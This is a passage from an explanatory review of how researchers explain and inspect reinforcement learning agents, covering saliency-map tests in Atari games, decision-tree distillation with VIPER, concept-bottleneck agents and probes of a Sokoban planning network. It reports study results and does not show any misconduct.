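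The totals show only that the short route is slightly better. The separate rows show that the robot accepts a risk of collision to arrive sooner, which a safety engineer would want to know. To get these rows, the designer has to divide the reward into meaningful parts and train a value estimate for each. The method also can't show a harm that the reward leaves out, so there would be no collision row if the designer had set no penalty for crashes.

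Critical-state detection identifies the states where a wrong choice would do the most harm. One measure is the gap between the highest and lowest action values in a state. In the corridor the gap is 0.81 at distance 3, 0.9 at distance 2 and 10 at distance 1, so the last square stands out. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that D. Amir and O. Amir published in 2018, uses this gap to find important states and shows a short clip of each one with the moments before and after it. Its variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also favors clips that differ from one another.

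These summaries reflect any errors in the agent's values. The robot whose technician caught it before each collision valued going forward from the last square at 8.1 instead of 0, which shrank the gap there from 10 to 1.9. A summary of only a few clips could then leave out the state where the robot is most likely to do harm.

### A test of saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues first reviewed 90 papers to see how researchers used saliency maps. Eleven used the maps as evidence about agents, making 46 claims in total. In every claim, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three claims had further experimental evidence. In one of these cases, researchers suspected that a Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet beside the path. The agent passed it and continued as it had in training.

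Many of the other claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent in Seaquest, a submarine game, had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Another was that a Pong agent attended to very little except its own paddle. Blüml and colleagues tested different Pong networks, and two of the three types lost badly once the opponent's paddle stopped moving. A developer who relied on the earlier claim about Pong would have had no reason to try that test.

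To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues proposed writing them in a fixed form: if certain objects are salient, the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. They tested three claims on Breakout and Amidar using ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which researchers can move objects directly and render the new scene. The agents had trained for 40 million iterations. For each altered scene, the researchers made three saliency maps, one from gradients, one by blurring small regions, and one by masking whole objects.

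Atrey and colleagues tested an interpretation of saliency maps in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to remove bricks. The maps often highlight a tunnel through the wall of bricks, which lets the ball reach the top layers, so people had concluded that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If that were true of tunnels in general, the highlighted area should follow the tunnel when it moves. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, however, the saliency around the tunnel depended heavily on its position, becoming weaker when the tunnel was on the left and stronger when it was on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern, and neither did reflecting the whole scene.

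In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player has to cover a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent used it to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways, averaging 50 runs for each. They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, kept it fixed for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. The agent's total reward changed under all four, typically because it died early, so the score did affect its behaviour. But the saliency of the score followed almost the same curve as in the unchanged game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was weak, between −0.10 and 0.29 across the reported results for the three kinds of map. The maps identified a relevant feature but did not show how the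 agent used it or how much harm changing it would do.

The third claim was that the agent avoids enemies by noticing when they come close, since nearby enemies had looked brighter to people watching the maps. In 1,000 frames, Atrey and colleagues found little relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency on the object maps. On the maps made by blurring, closer enemies were somewhat brighter (correlations of −0.19 to −0.32). But when the researchers moved the enemies, these maps showed a statistically significant effect for only one of the five, and the other two kinds of map showed none.

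Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Their experiments support this, although they cover only three claims, two games and one training algorithm. The experiments also test the conclusions people draw from maps more than the maps themselves. If the Breakout agent had learned to use tunnels only on the right, a map that dimmed when the tunnel moved left would have been accurate, and the mistake would have been in the claim that the agent aims at tunnels.

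### Measuring fidelity

A more general way to test an explanation is to remove the features it ranks highest and measure how much the policy's output or return changes. Removing the same number of features at random gives a baseline. If painting over the brightest 5 per cent of pixels changes the robot's action in 60 images out of 100, while painting over a random 5 per cent changes it in 3, the map has found pixels that affect the policy's choice of action. A 2024 benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, which Saulières describes, makes such comparisons easier by providing shared environments and ready-made versions of the methods. It scores the methods on fidelity, stability and computing time.

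However, a program can't remove part of an image without putting something in its place. If it covers the crate with a grey square, the robot's network receives an image unlike any in its training, and the output may change because of the square itself. A large grey square might even look like a wall. Atrey and colleagues describe such changes as inconsistent with the process that generates the game's images, and warn that the network's response to them may not be well defined. Shapley values have a similar problem. If the robot has two distance sensors that both read 1, replacing one reading with a typical value of 3 produces a pair of readings that no corridor could give.

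A fidelity test can also favour an explanation method that resembles it. A perturbation map ranks patches of an image by how much the output changes when a program paints over them. If the test paints over the same patches in the same way, the map will score well even if the painting produces meaningless images.

Changing the game's state, as ToyBox allows, avoids unnatural images because the game draws the new scene itself. But researchers need a simulator they can control, and one change may alter more than they intended. For example, moving the robot away from the crate also changes its distance from the dock. Saulières also describes a different approach by Wäldchen and colleagues (2022), whose agent played Connect4 while seeing only the squares that an explanation method had marked as important. They measured how often it won to test whether those squares contain enough information to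 play well.

Researchers usually measure the fidelity of a simplified copy of a policy, such as a decision tree, by the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the network. This measure can be misleading when a few states matter much more than the rest. If a run lasts 100 steps and the copy chooses a different action only at the final turn before the crate, its fidelity is 99 per cent, yet it predicts a crash in every run that the network would complete safely.

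### What people learn from explanations

An explanation can be faithful to the policy and still not help anyone. Of the 238 papers Saulières counts, only 55 included a user study, and only 55 compared their method with other explanation methods. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) divide existing evaluations into fidelity measures, ratings of satisfaction and trust, and tests of whether people can predict what the agent will do. They propose adding a test of whether an explanation helps repair a broken agent.

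People's ratings of explanations are the easiest evidence to collect. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 people compared pairs of explanations and preferred those that covered the strategy and gave plenty of information. The example was so simple that the best next action was usually obvious, which may have made explanations of single actions seem pointless. People may also prefer an explanation that doesn't help them predict what the agent will do.

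Another weak test is whether people can match an explanation to the right scene. They were able to do this with the object saliency maps in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), but a map can resemble its scene without revealing much about the policy.

Studies that test whether explanations help people understand an agent have given mixed results. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, divided 124 non-experts into four groups and scored their understanding of an agent in a simple strategy game. People who saw both saliency maps and bars showing the decomposed reward did significantly better than those who saw no explanation. Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement.

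Counterfactual states did better in a study by Olson and colleagues (2021), which Rachum and colleagues summarise. The researchers gave a Space Invaders agent a flaw by hiding the pixels that showed the ship's position. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57 to 90 per cent after they looked at counterfactual states. The effect is large, but the study tested only one deliberate flaw in one game. The kind of counterfactual also matters. In the user study for *RACCER*, people saw ten states with the agent's actions, then predicted its actions in ten more states without any explanation. Those who had learned from RACCER's counterfactuals predicted better than those who had learned from *GANterfactual-RL*'s.

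*Comparing explanations in RL* (Pierson, Arendt and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of policy summary. Pierson's master's thesis, *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance And Perception*, describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which 232 participants each answered questions about two of four Ms. Pac-Man agents. One group watched video summaries made with a modified HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, another received explanations built from data about how the agents had played, and a third received both. The questions covered the agents' next moves, the parts of the maze important to them, the risks they faced and their overall ability.

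The explanations built from data led to more correct answers than the videos, though which kind helped most depended on the context. People's trust in their assessments did not correspond to how well they performed. This is a serious safety problem because an explanation could make an engineer more willing to approve a robot without making the engineer better at spotting a dangerous one.

Small studies may also miss real benefits. The randomised trial in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested whether explanations helped people recognise why an agent had failed. In the trial, 37 people received explanations and 33 did not. A trial with groups of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but it would often miss a smaller improvement.

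Recent studies set harder tasks. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) trained separate agents for four different goals and asked people to identify an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions, a task close to the problem of goal misgeneralisation. It compared four explanation methods, two that dealt only with the next action and two that dealt with the future. *CausalXRL* (2026) tested predictions several steps ahead in MicroRTS, a small strategy game. Some participants could inspect a graph of causes and effects for the current state, while a control group could not.

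Each time someone retrains an agent, they have to decide whether the new policy is better than the old one. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this task in *Assessing Policy Updates*. Their participants gave feedback to an agent, which can leave its policy unchanged or make it worse, and then judged whether the resulting update had helped.

Researchers can score such tests because they know the right answer in advance, having planted the flaw, chosen the goal or measured both versions of the policy. A developer inspecting a new warehouse robot has no known answer to check against, and may not know whether the robot has a flaw.

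## Can a policy be built so that people can read it?

A developer can avoid the problem of unfaithful explanations by putting a readable policy in control of the robot. The developer can train such a policy directly, or distil a trained network into a simpler model and use that model instead. Saulières lists 54 works on direct training and 34 on distillation. Decision trees are the most common type of distilled policy. Directly trained policies also include sets of rules, equations, programs, and hierarchies in which one policy chooses among simpler ones.

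### From three leaves to a thousand

Suppose the corridor robot has a distance sensor and a second sensor that detects people ahead. Turning anywhere except at the last square leaves the robot where it was, so it can turn on the spot to wait for someone to pass. A decision tree for this job needs three leaves, the end points that hold the actions:

```
Is the distance to the crate 1?
  yes: turn
  no:  is a person ahead?
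         yes: turn
         no:  go forward
```

The same policy can be written as one rule, "go forward if the distance is more than 1 and nobody is ahead, otherwise turn". It can also be written as an equation, where the robot goes forward if d − 3p > 1, d is the distance, and p is 1 if a person is ahead and 0 if not. The equation is shorter, but a reader has to work out why the 3 is there.

A policy can also be written as a program, which can include memory, loops and arithmetic. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a program that drove similarly. The programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and perform better in environments not used in training.

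Trees grow quickly as sensors are added. On a wet floor the robot may slide two squares, so with a wetness sensor it should also wait at distance 2 until the floor dries. That takes the tree from three leaves to five. With ten on-or-off sensors, a full binary tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves. Some rules need fewer: "wait if any of the ten sensors is on" takes 11 leaves, and "wait if at least five are on" takes 462. The second rule is much shorter as an equation, which counts the sensors that are on and checks whether the total is at least 5.

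Letting each question combine several inputs can shrink a tree, as in the tree programs of *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The robot's tree would then need only one question, "is d − 3p > 1?", and two leaves. But such questions are harder to read. User studies cited in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) found ordinary trees easier to understand than models built from equations, including trees whose questions combine inputs.

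### Copying a network with VIPER

The simplest way to copy a network is behaviour cloning, which means running the network, recording each state with the action it chose, and fitting a tree to the record. The tree's behaviour tends to drift from the network's. If the network always keeps the robot in the middle of an aisle, the tree has no example of how to steer back when the robot strays towards a shelf, so the robot will probably stray further. An older algorithm called DAgger lets the tree drive and records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches. Kohler and colleagues fitted about 40,000 small policies to expert networks, and behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on both simple control tasks and simulated robots.

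DAgger still treats every disagreement with the network as equally bad. VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) presented in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, also takes account of what a mistake would cost:

1. Run the trained network for several episodes and record each state with the network's action.
2. Give each recorded state the weight w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a). This is the return the agent would lose by taking the worst action there, according to the network's values.
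3. Draw a training set from the record, picking states in proportion to their weights, and fit a decision tree to it.
4. Let this tree control the agent. Label every state it reaches with the action the network would have taken, and add these to the record.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the tree that does best in validation.

This weight is the same gap between action values that HIGHLIGHTS uses to find important states. In the corridor, it means the tree is trained on the last square about 11 times as often as the one before it, assuming the robot visits both equally. If the tree is too small to copy the whole policy, it will probably make its mistakes on other squares.

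Bastani and colleagues constructed a task in which a policy that agrees with the teacher in all states but one earns no reward, while a policy that disagrees almost everywhere earns nearly the maximum. A method that only counts disagreements would choose the first policy.

The extracted trees scored as well as the networks on three tasks and slightly worse on a fourth, half-cheetah, which involves a simulated running robot.

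| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong (one paddle and a wall) | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Nodes include both questions and leaves, so the Atari Pong tree has 385 leaves. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same perfect score. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not give the best performance for their size, so they are larger than they need to be.

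Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a verifier, a program that proves a property or finds a counterexample, can check them quickly. Their proofs varied a lot across tasks, and the strongest result was for toy Pong. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the verifier found that the paddle could oscillate and miss the ball when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree, and the verifier then proved that the policy never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and its vertical speed is within set limits. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked.

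For cart-pole, the researchers proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, using a simplified linear model of its motion. For a separate tree, copied from a different teacher, they proved that it returns the pole to balance from a small region around the upright position. They had no model of Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the tree wins. Instead, for just five states, they calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree changed its action. Each calculation took under three seconds. The same calculation for a network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four of the states, and had not finished after an hour in the fifth.

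### Training the readable policy directly

Even careful copying can produce a poor policy if the teacher's behaviour is too complicated for a small tree. Suppose the network steers the robot between crates along the shortest route. A three-leaf tree cannot reproduce all those turns, so a robot following the copy may crash. The best three-leaf policy might instead take the longer, empty route. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) calls this an imitation gap. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) also warns that a distilled tree performs poorly when a tree is a bad approximation of the expert.

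The alternative is to optimise the tree for return from the start, but the usual training method does not work on trees. That method changes each number slightly in whichever direction improves the result. If the robot measures distance in whole squares, moving a tree's threshold from 1.4 to 1.5 changes no decision, so the calculation does not show which direction is better.

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. Their method, SYMPOL, rounds every answer to yes or no when the tree chooses an action, but treats the answers as smooth curves when it calculates corrections. The critic is still a neural network, but the policy remains readable because the critic is used only in training. Training a tree this way can be unstable, since a change to the top question may send most states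 down different branches. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on.

The resulting trees average about 50 nodes. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats the main claim for SYMPOL, that it loses no information between training and use, because people read the same tree that was optimised in training. That is true, but a network might still have scored higher. Marton and colleagues report scores comparable to those of full networks in most of their test environments, which are standard benchmarks.

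Other methods search for the best tree of a given size. According to Xiong and colleagues, the method in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* could handle roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states and trees up to about 5 to 7 levels deep, and it needed hours to surpass VIPER in some larger tasks. Their method alternates between evaluating the current tree and finding the best tree for the resulting values, and they report that it is about ten times faster. Both methods need a list of every state and its transition probabilities, which would be impractical for a robot with even a 100-pixel camera, however fast the solver.

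### Named concepts and the Pong shortcut

A decision tree that splits on whether pixel 4,017 is brighter than 90 is hardly easier to read than a neural network. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) therefore introduces Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), whose decisions can depend only on named concepts.

A SCoBot works in three stages. An object extractor turns each image into a list of objects with properties such as position, size and colour. Fixed functions then calculate relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between the ball and a paddle. Finally, an action selector chooses a move using only this information. Delfosse and colleagues trained the selector as a small network with PPO, then used VIPER to distil it into a tree.

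The relations help keep the tree small. Suppose the ball and the paddle can each be at any of ten heights. A tree that tests one height at a time needs 19 leaves to decide whether the ball is above the paddle, but one given the difference in height needs two. When the researchers removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine Atari games. The neural versions did noticeably worse in only one, because a network can learn to compute relations itself.

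In the state the researchers examined, the tree for Pong unexpectedly chose its move by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that the researchers measured a 99.6 per cent correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's. They suggest that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers on the screen.

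To check this, the researchers hid the opponent's paddle while the opponent kept playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary deep agents fell to about the level of random play. Saliency maps had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. Anyone could have run the same test on a deep agent, but reading the tree gave the researchers a reason to try it.

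Deleting the opponent from the list of objects fixed this, because the agent could no longer use the opponent's position. The new agents could play with the opponent visible or hidden, and scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 before. Bastani and colleagues list Pong inputs that describe only the ball and the player's own paddle, so their tree could not have learned this shortcut.

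Delfosse and colleagues also guided agents in other games by removing concepts they thought irrelevant and sometimes adding rewards. The table gives average scores over three training runs.

| Game | Random | Human | Deep agent | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 23.1 | 160.7 | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |
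| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 3,035 | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,336 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −23.8 | −8.3 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

In Kangaroo, where the unguided agent also preferred punching monkeys, the guided agent completed the level after the researchers added a reward for progress towards the joey. In Skiing, the researchers needed two attempts. They first added a reward for staying close to the flags, but the agent learned to stop between them, so they added a reward for speed.

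They conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as deep agents in every game. But the guided Boxing agent did clearly worse, scoring 69.0 against the deep agent's 90.3. Its guides had removed the boxers' earlier positions, which may have left it with less information about movement. The deep agents were also a fairly weak baseline, since they trained for only 20 million frames, a tenth as many as the agents in Blüml and colleagues' tests. On an older version of the games, which does not randomly repeat actions, the same kind of deep agent scored 20.9 in Pong and 13,297 in Kangaroo.

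### Dividing the task into linear pieces

Decision trees suit yes-or-no questions but are awkward for a motor that can apply any force between two limits, because each leaf usually holds one fixed action. In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) instead divide the states into regions and give each region its own linear function.

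Their algorithm starts with one function and fits it to 100 recorded runs of the network. It then uses the network's critic to value the actions this function would take, and selects the lowest-valued states among those far enough from the region's centre. It groups these states into clusters, makes each cluster the centre of a new region, and fits the functions again. In each state, the policy uses the function of the nearest centre, so the regions form a Voronoi diagram. This way of choosing regions is cruder than VIPER's weighting, because a state can have a low value no matter how well the copy acts there.

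A small example is easy to follow. In MountainCar, a car in a valley has to back up the left slope to gain enough speed to climb the right one. One copy used three regions, and in the region where the car starts, the force is

F = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567

where x is position and v is velocity. At x = −0.5, a stationary car gets a push of −0.64, to the left. Once it is moving right faster than about 0.016, the push is to the right. In the last region, near the top, the force is always 1.

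The copy for BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, is much harder to read. It has about 117 regions on average. With 24 inputs and four motors, each region's function contains 100 numbers, so the copy has about 11,700, not counting the positions of the centres. That is more than twice the 5,152 weights in the small camera network used as an example of opacity. Using the critic to place new centres does keep the number of regions down, since placing them at random took roughly two to three times as many. But Deproost and colleagues concede that the boundaries between regions may be too complex to give any insight.

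### Does readability cost performance?

Kohler and colleagues argue that a more interpretable policy does not necessarily perform worse and sometimes performs better. They found that no form of policy had the best balance of interpretability and performance across all tasks. Small networks tended to match their teachers (the policies they were trained to imitate) most often on simple control tasks, and trees did so on Atari games with the objects already extracted. On average, though, even the best imitation methods fell short of the teachers on the Atari games and simulated robots.

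In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The table shows some of their results alongside those of Deproost and colleagues.

| Work | Task | Size of the copy | Copy's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deproost and colleagues | MountainCar | 6 pieces | 90.8 | 93.7 |
| Deproost and colleagues | LunarLander | 56 pieces | 154.8 | 161.8 |
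| Deproost and colleagues | BipedalWalker | 117 pieces | 226 | 313 |
| Ringer and Tokic | CartPole | Up to 1,024 leaves | 488 | 500 |
| Ringer and Tokic | LunarLander | Up to 1,024 leaves | 233 | 149 |
| Ringer and Tokic | HalfCheetah | Up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Walker2d | Up to 1,024 leaves | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The losses are small on simple tasks but large on the walking and running robots (28 per cent for BipedalWalker, 44 per cent for HalfCheetah and 54 per cent for Walker2d). In Ringer and Tokic's LunarLander test, the tree did better than its teacher network, possibly because the network had overfitted.

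These results show how much performance distillation loses, but a readable policy may not have to lose that much. A better search might find a tree of the same size that makes the robot run faster, perhaps with a gait quite unlike the network's. But nobody has shown that such a tree exists for these robots, and the exact methods that could settle the question work only on much smaller tasks. For now, developers who want a readable policy can expect to lose some performance on a walking robot, though they may lose none on a simple controller.

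### Large trees and learned features

Kohler and colleagues, following Lipton, distinguish working out a single action from reading the whole policy. Working out one action can be easy even in a tree with 1,024 leaves, since a balanced one reaches an action in only ten questions. Reading the whole tree at ten seconds a leaf would take almost three hours. The reader would then know what the robot does in each state but would still have to trace how one action leads to the next. Even the toy Pong tree, with just 16 leaves, had a fault that Bastani and colleagues found with a verifier. Being able to read the tree helped them afterwards, when they examined the counterexample and repaired the tree by hand.

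There is no agreed size at which a tree stops being readable. Kohler and colleagues use a policy's running time and its size in bytes as proxies for the effort a person needs to read it. Ringer and Tokic count leaves, but acknowledge that they have not tested this measure on people and that a larger tree with clearer questions might be easier to read.

Pruning a large tree can also make it less safe. Ringer and Tokic's method removes the branches that the agent visits least, then runs the policy again and rejects the cut if the return falls too far. But the branch that makes a robot stop for a person may be one of the least visited. If removing it causes one crash in 1,000 runs, the average return will barely change, so the method would probably accept the cut.

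A readable form is little use if the inputs have no clear meaning. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gives this decision boundary for a Ms. Pac-Man agent:

f(x) = 4.95 + 0.00405x₃ − 0.00739x₈ + 0.00476x₉ − 0.00618x₁₀ + 0.00351x₁₁ + 0.00347x₁₄

A person can calculate it by hand, but the coefficient of x₈ tells them nothing unless they know what x₈ measures.

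Naming the inputs solves this only if the names are accurate. Delfosse and colleagues took their objects from the game's memory, which is almost always correct. When they trained neural versions of their agents with 5 per cent of objects missing at random and small errors in position, the agents learned comparable policies in every game but Kangaroo. A real camera system may make more persistent errors. If its network fails to recognise a brown crate under new lamps, it may miss the same crate in every frame until the robot hits it. The three-leaf tree would show that the robot went forward because the distance reading was 3, but someone would have to examine the network that produced the reading to find out why it was wrong.

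## Can researchers find the algorithm a trained network has learned?

If a camera network outputs a distance of 3 when the crate is at 1, an engineer who wants to know why has to examine how the network computes its answer from the image. Mechanistic interpretability tries to do this in enough detail to describe the algorithm a network has learned. Some of the most detailed results for a reinforcement learning agent come from a network that plays a small puzzle game, and even that network's behaviour is only partly explained.

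### Probes and interventions

The work usually starts with a guess. An engineer proposes a concept that the network might use, such as "there is a crate on the next square". They show the network thousands of images, record its activations (the numbers its units output for each image), and label each image according to whether a crate is there. They then train a probe, a simple model that predicts the label from the activations. A linear probe gives each possible label k a score

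score(k) = w_k · g

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of learned weights, one per activation. The probe picks the label with the highest score.

A complicated probe could compute the answer itself, so its success would reveal little about the network. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that restricting probes to simple functions avoids such trivial results. Even a simple probe needs a baseline. If a probe detects the crate in 92 per cent of images, but one trained directly on the pixels detects it in 90 per cent, the crate was almost as easy to detect before the network processed the images. Another baseline is a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights, which shows how much of the success comes from the network's structure rather than its training.

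A probe that clearly beats its baselines shows that the activations contain information about the crate, but the network may not use that information. Suppose every crate in the images stands under a lamp, and one unit responds to lamps but has no effect on the robot's actions. A probe could predict crates very well from that unit. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) similarly treats probes mainly as evidence that information is present, and interventions mainly as evidence that behaviour depends on it.

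The engineer therefore changes the activations and watches what the robot does. A linear probe offers an easy way to do this, because its weights can be added to the activations:

g′ = g + w_k

If the robot now turns in an empty corridor as if a crate were ahead, the network uses that pattern of activations. But almost any large change might make the robot turn, so the engineer should also try random vectors of the same size. Other interventions erase a concept from the activations or replace some activations with those from a different input. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds that an edit should change the targeted information without corrupting the rest.

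### The Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player moves around an 8-by-8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. Programs that play such games well often have an explicit model of the game, which they use to try out moves before choosing one. The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent has no such model and learns only from reward, yet it rivals agents that have an explicit model, and it solves more levels when it gets extra computing time before its first move.

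The DRC is a recurrent network with three layers. Each layer stores its memory in 32 grids, called channels, and each channel has one number for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs three rounds of updates, called ticks, and each tick updates all three layers.

The agent benefits from extra time, which suggests that it plans, but a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside the network. They define planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on the result.

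The researchers proposed two concepts for each square of the board. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. They could label the squares only after recording a whole episode, so a probe for either concept has to predict what the agent will do later.

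The smallest probes take as input the 32 activations at one square of one layer, so they need 160 weights to predict the five values. Because the right answer for most squares is "never", Bush and colleagues scored the probes by macro F1, which computes an F1 score for each of the five values and averages them. If 90 per cent of squares were "never", a probe that always gave that answer would be 90 per cent accurate but have a macro F1 of only 0.19.

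The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to their input improved the raw-board baseline considerably but barely helped the probes on the activations. The network therefore seems to store its prediction for each square at the matching position in its memory.

### Watching a plan form

The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, tend to form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues followed these routes from tick to tick. Some grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target until they met a box, and several could grow at once. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard planning method that searches from both the start and the goal.

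Some routes that would not have worked also changed. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Within a few ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and then one box's route changed to lead to a different target.

The researchers selected these examples from levels they had designed to make plans easy to see, and they describe the evidence as qualitative. In a broader test over 1,000 episodes, they held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could read the two concepts well.

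To test whether the plans control behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to test the agent's own path and 200 to test the path of a box. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

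| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between the five sets tried. This may be because the agent had only two sensible routes, so disturbing the short one could be enough to send it down the other. The result for boxes in the first layer is therefore the weakest, but elsewhere the vectors taken from the probes did much better than the random ones. This is good evidence that the agent acts on what the probes read, but it doesn't show how the network builds a plan, because the researchers changed the plan without examining the weights that produce it.

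### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined those weights in another DRC network, trained for two billion steps. They inspected all 96 channels by eye and found that many can be read without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

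The researchers tested their labels on 10,000 moves by editing channels to make the agent take a different action. The table shows how often this worked for the groups they reported.

| What the channels encode | Number of channels | Success of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Future pushes of a box, by direction | 20 | 86.3% |
| Future moves of the agent, by direction | 10 | 53.2% |
| Several directions combined | 29 | |
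| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Next action, across the whole board | 4 | 99.7% |
| Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 | |
| No clear meaning | 21 | |

The agent-movement channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves when it was pushing one. Probes from earlier work scored 82.5 per cent for boxes and 20.7 per cent for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes scored lower than the channels because they also use channels that merely correlate with the plan. The gap is small for boxes, but the gap for the agent's movements shows that a probe can predict behaviour well and still be unreliable for changing it.

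Some channels hold moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others hold later moves. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. It stores the later push in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term channel when the earlier push is over.

The network extends its plan using convolution kernels, small grids of weights that calculate each square's new value from the squares around it. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and its target is square 6, so the agent must push it right from each of squares 1 to 5. In a simplified version of the process, the network first activates the "box right" channel at squares 1 and 5. One kernel then extends the activation forward from square 1 to square 2, and another extends it backward from square 5 to square 4. At the next update, both extensions reach square 3.

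Other kernels pass the activation to a channel for a different direction, which lets the route turn. These kernels have smaller weights, so the route usually goes straight until something blocks it. Near walls and targets, negative contributions stop the route from growing.

The same kernels that extend plans also remove bad branches. When a route runs into a wall, the wall produces a negative value at the end of the route. The kernels carry this value back along the route, erasing the route square by square, which lets another branch grow. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values positive. In one level, the network then kept the failed branch and ran its plan through the wall. Across 512 levels, the change prevented the erasure in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. The researchers suggest that the short-term figure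 is lower because negative values have other uses in those channels.

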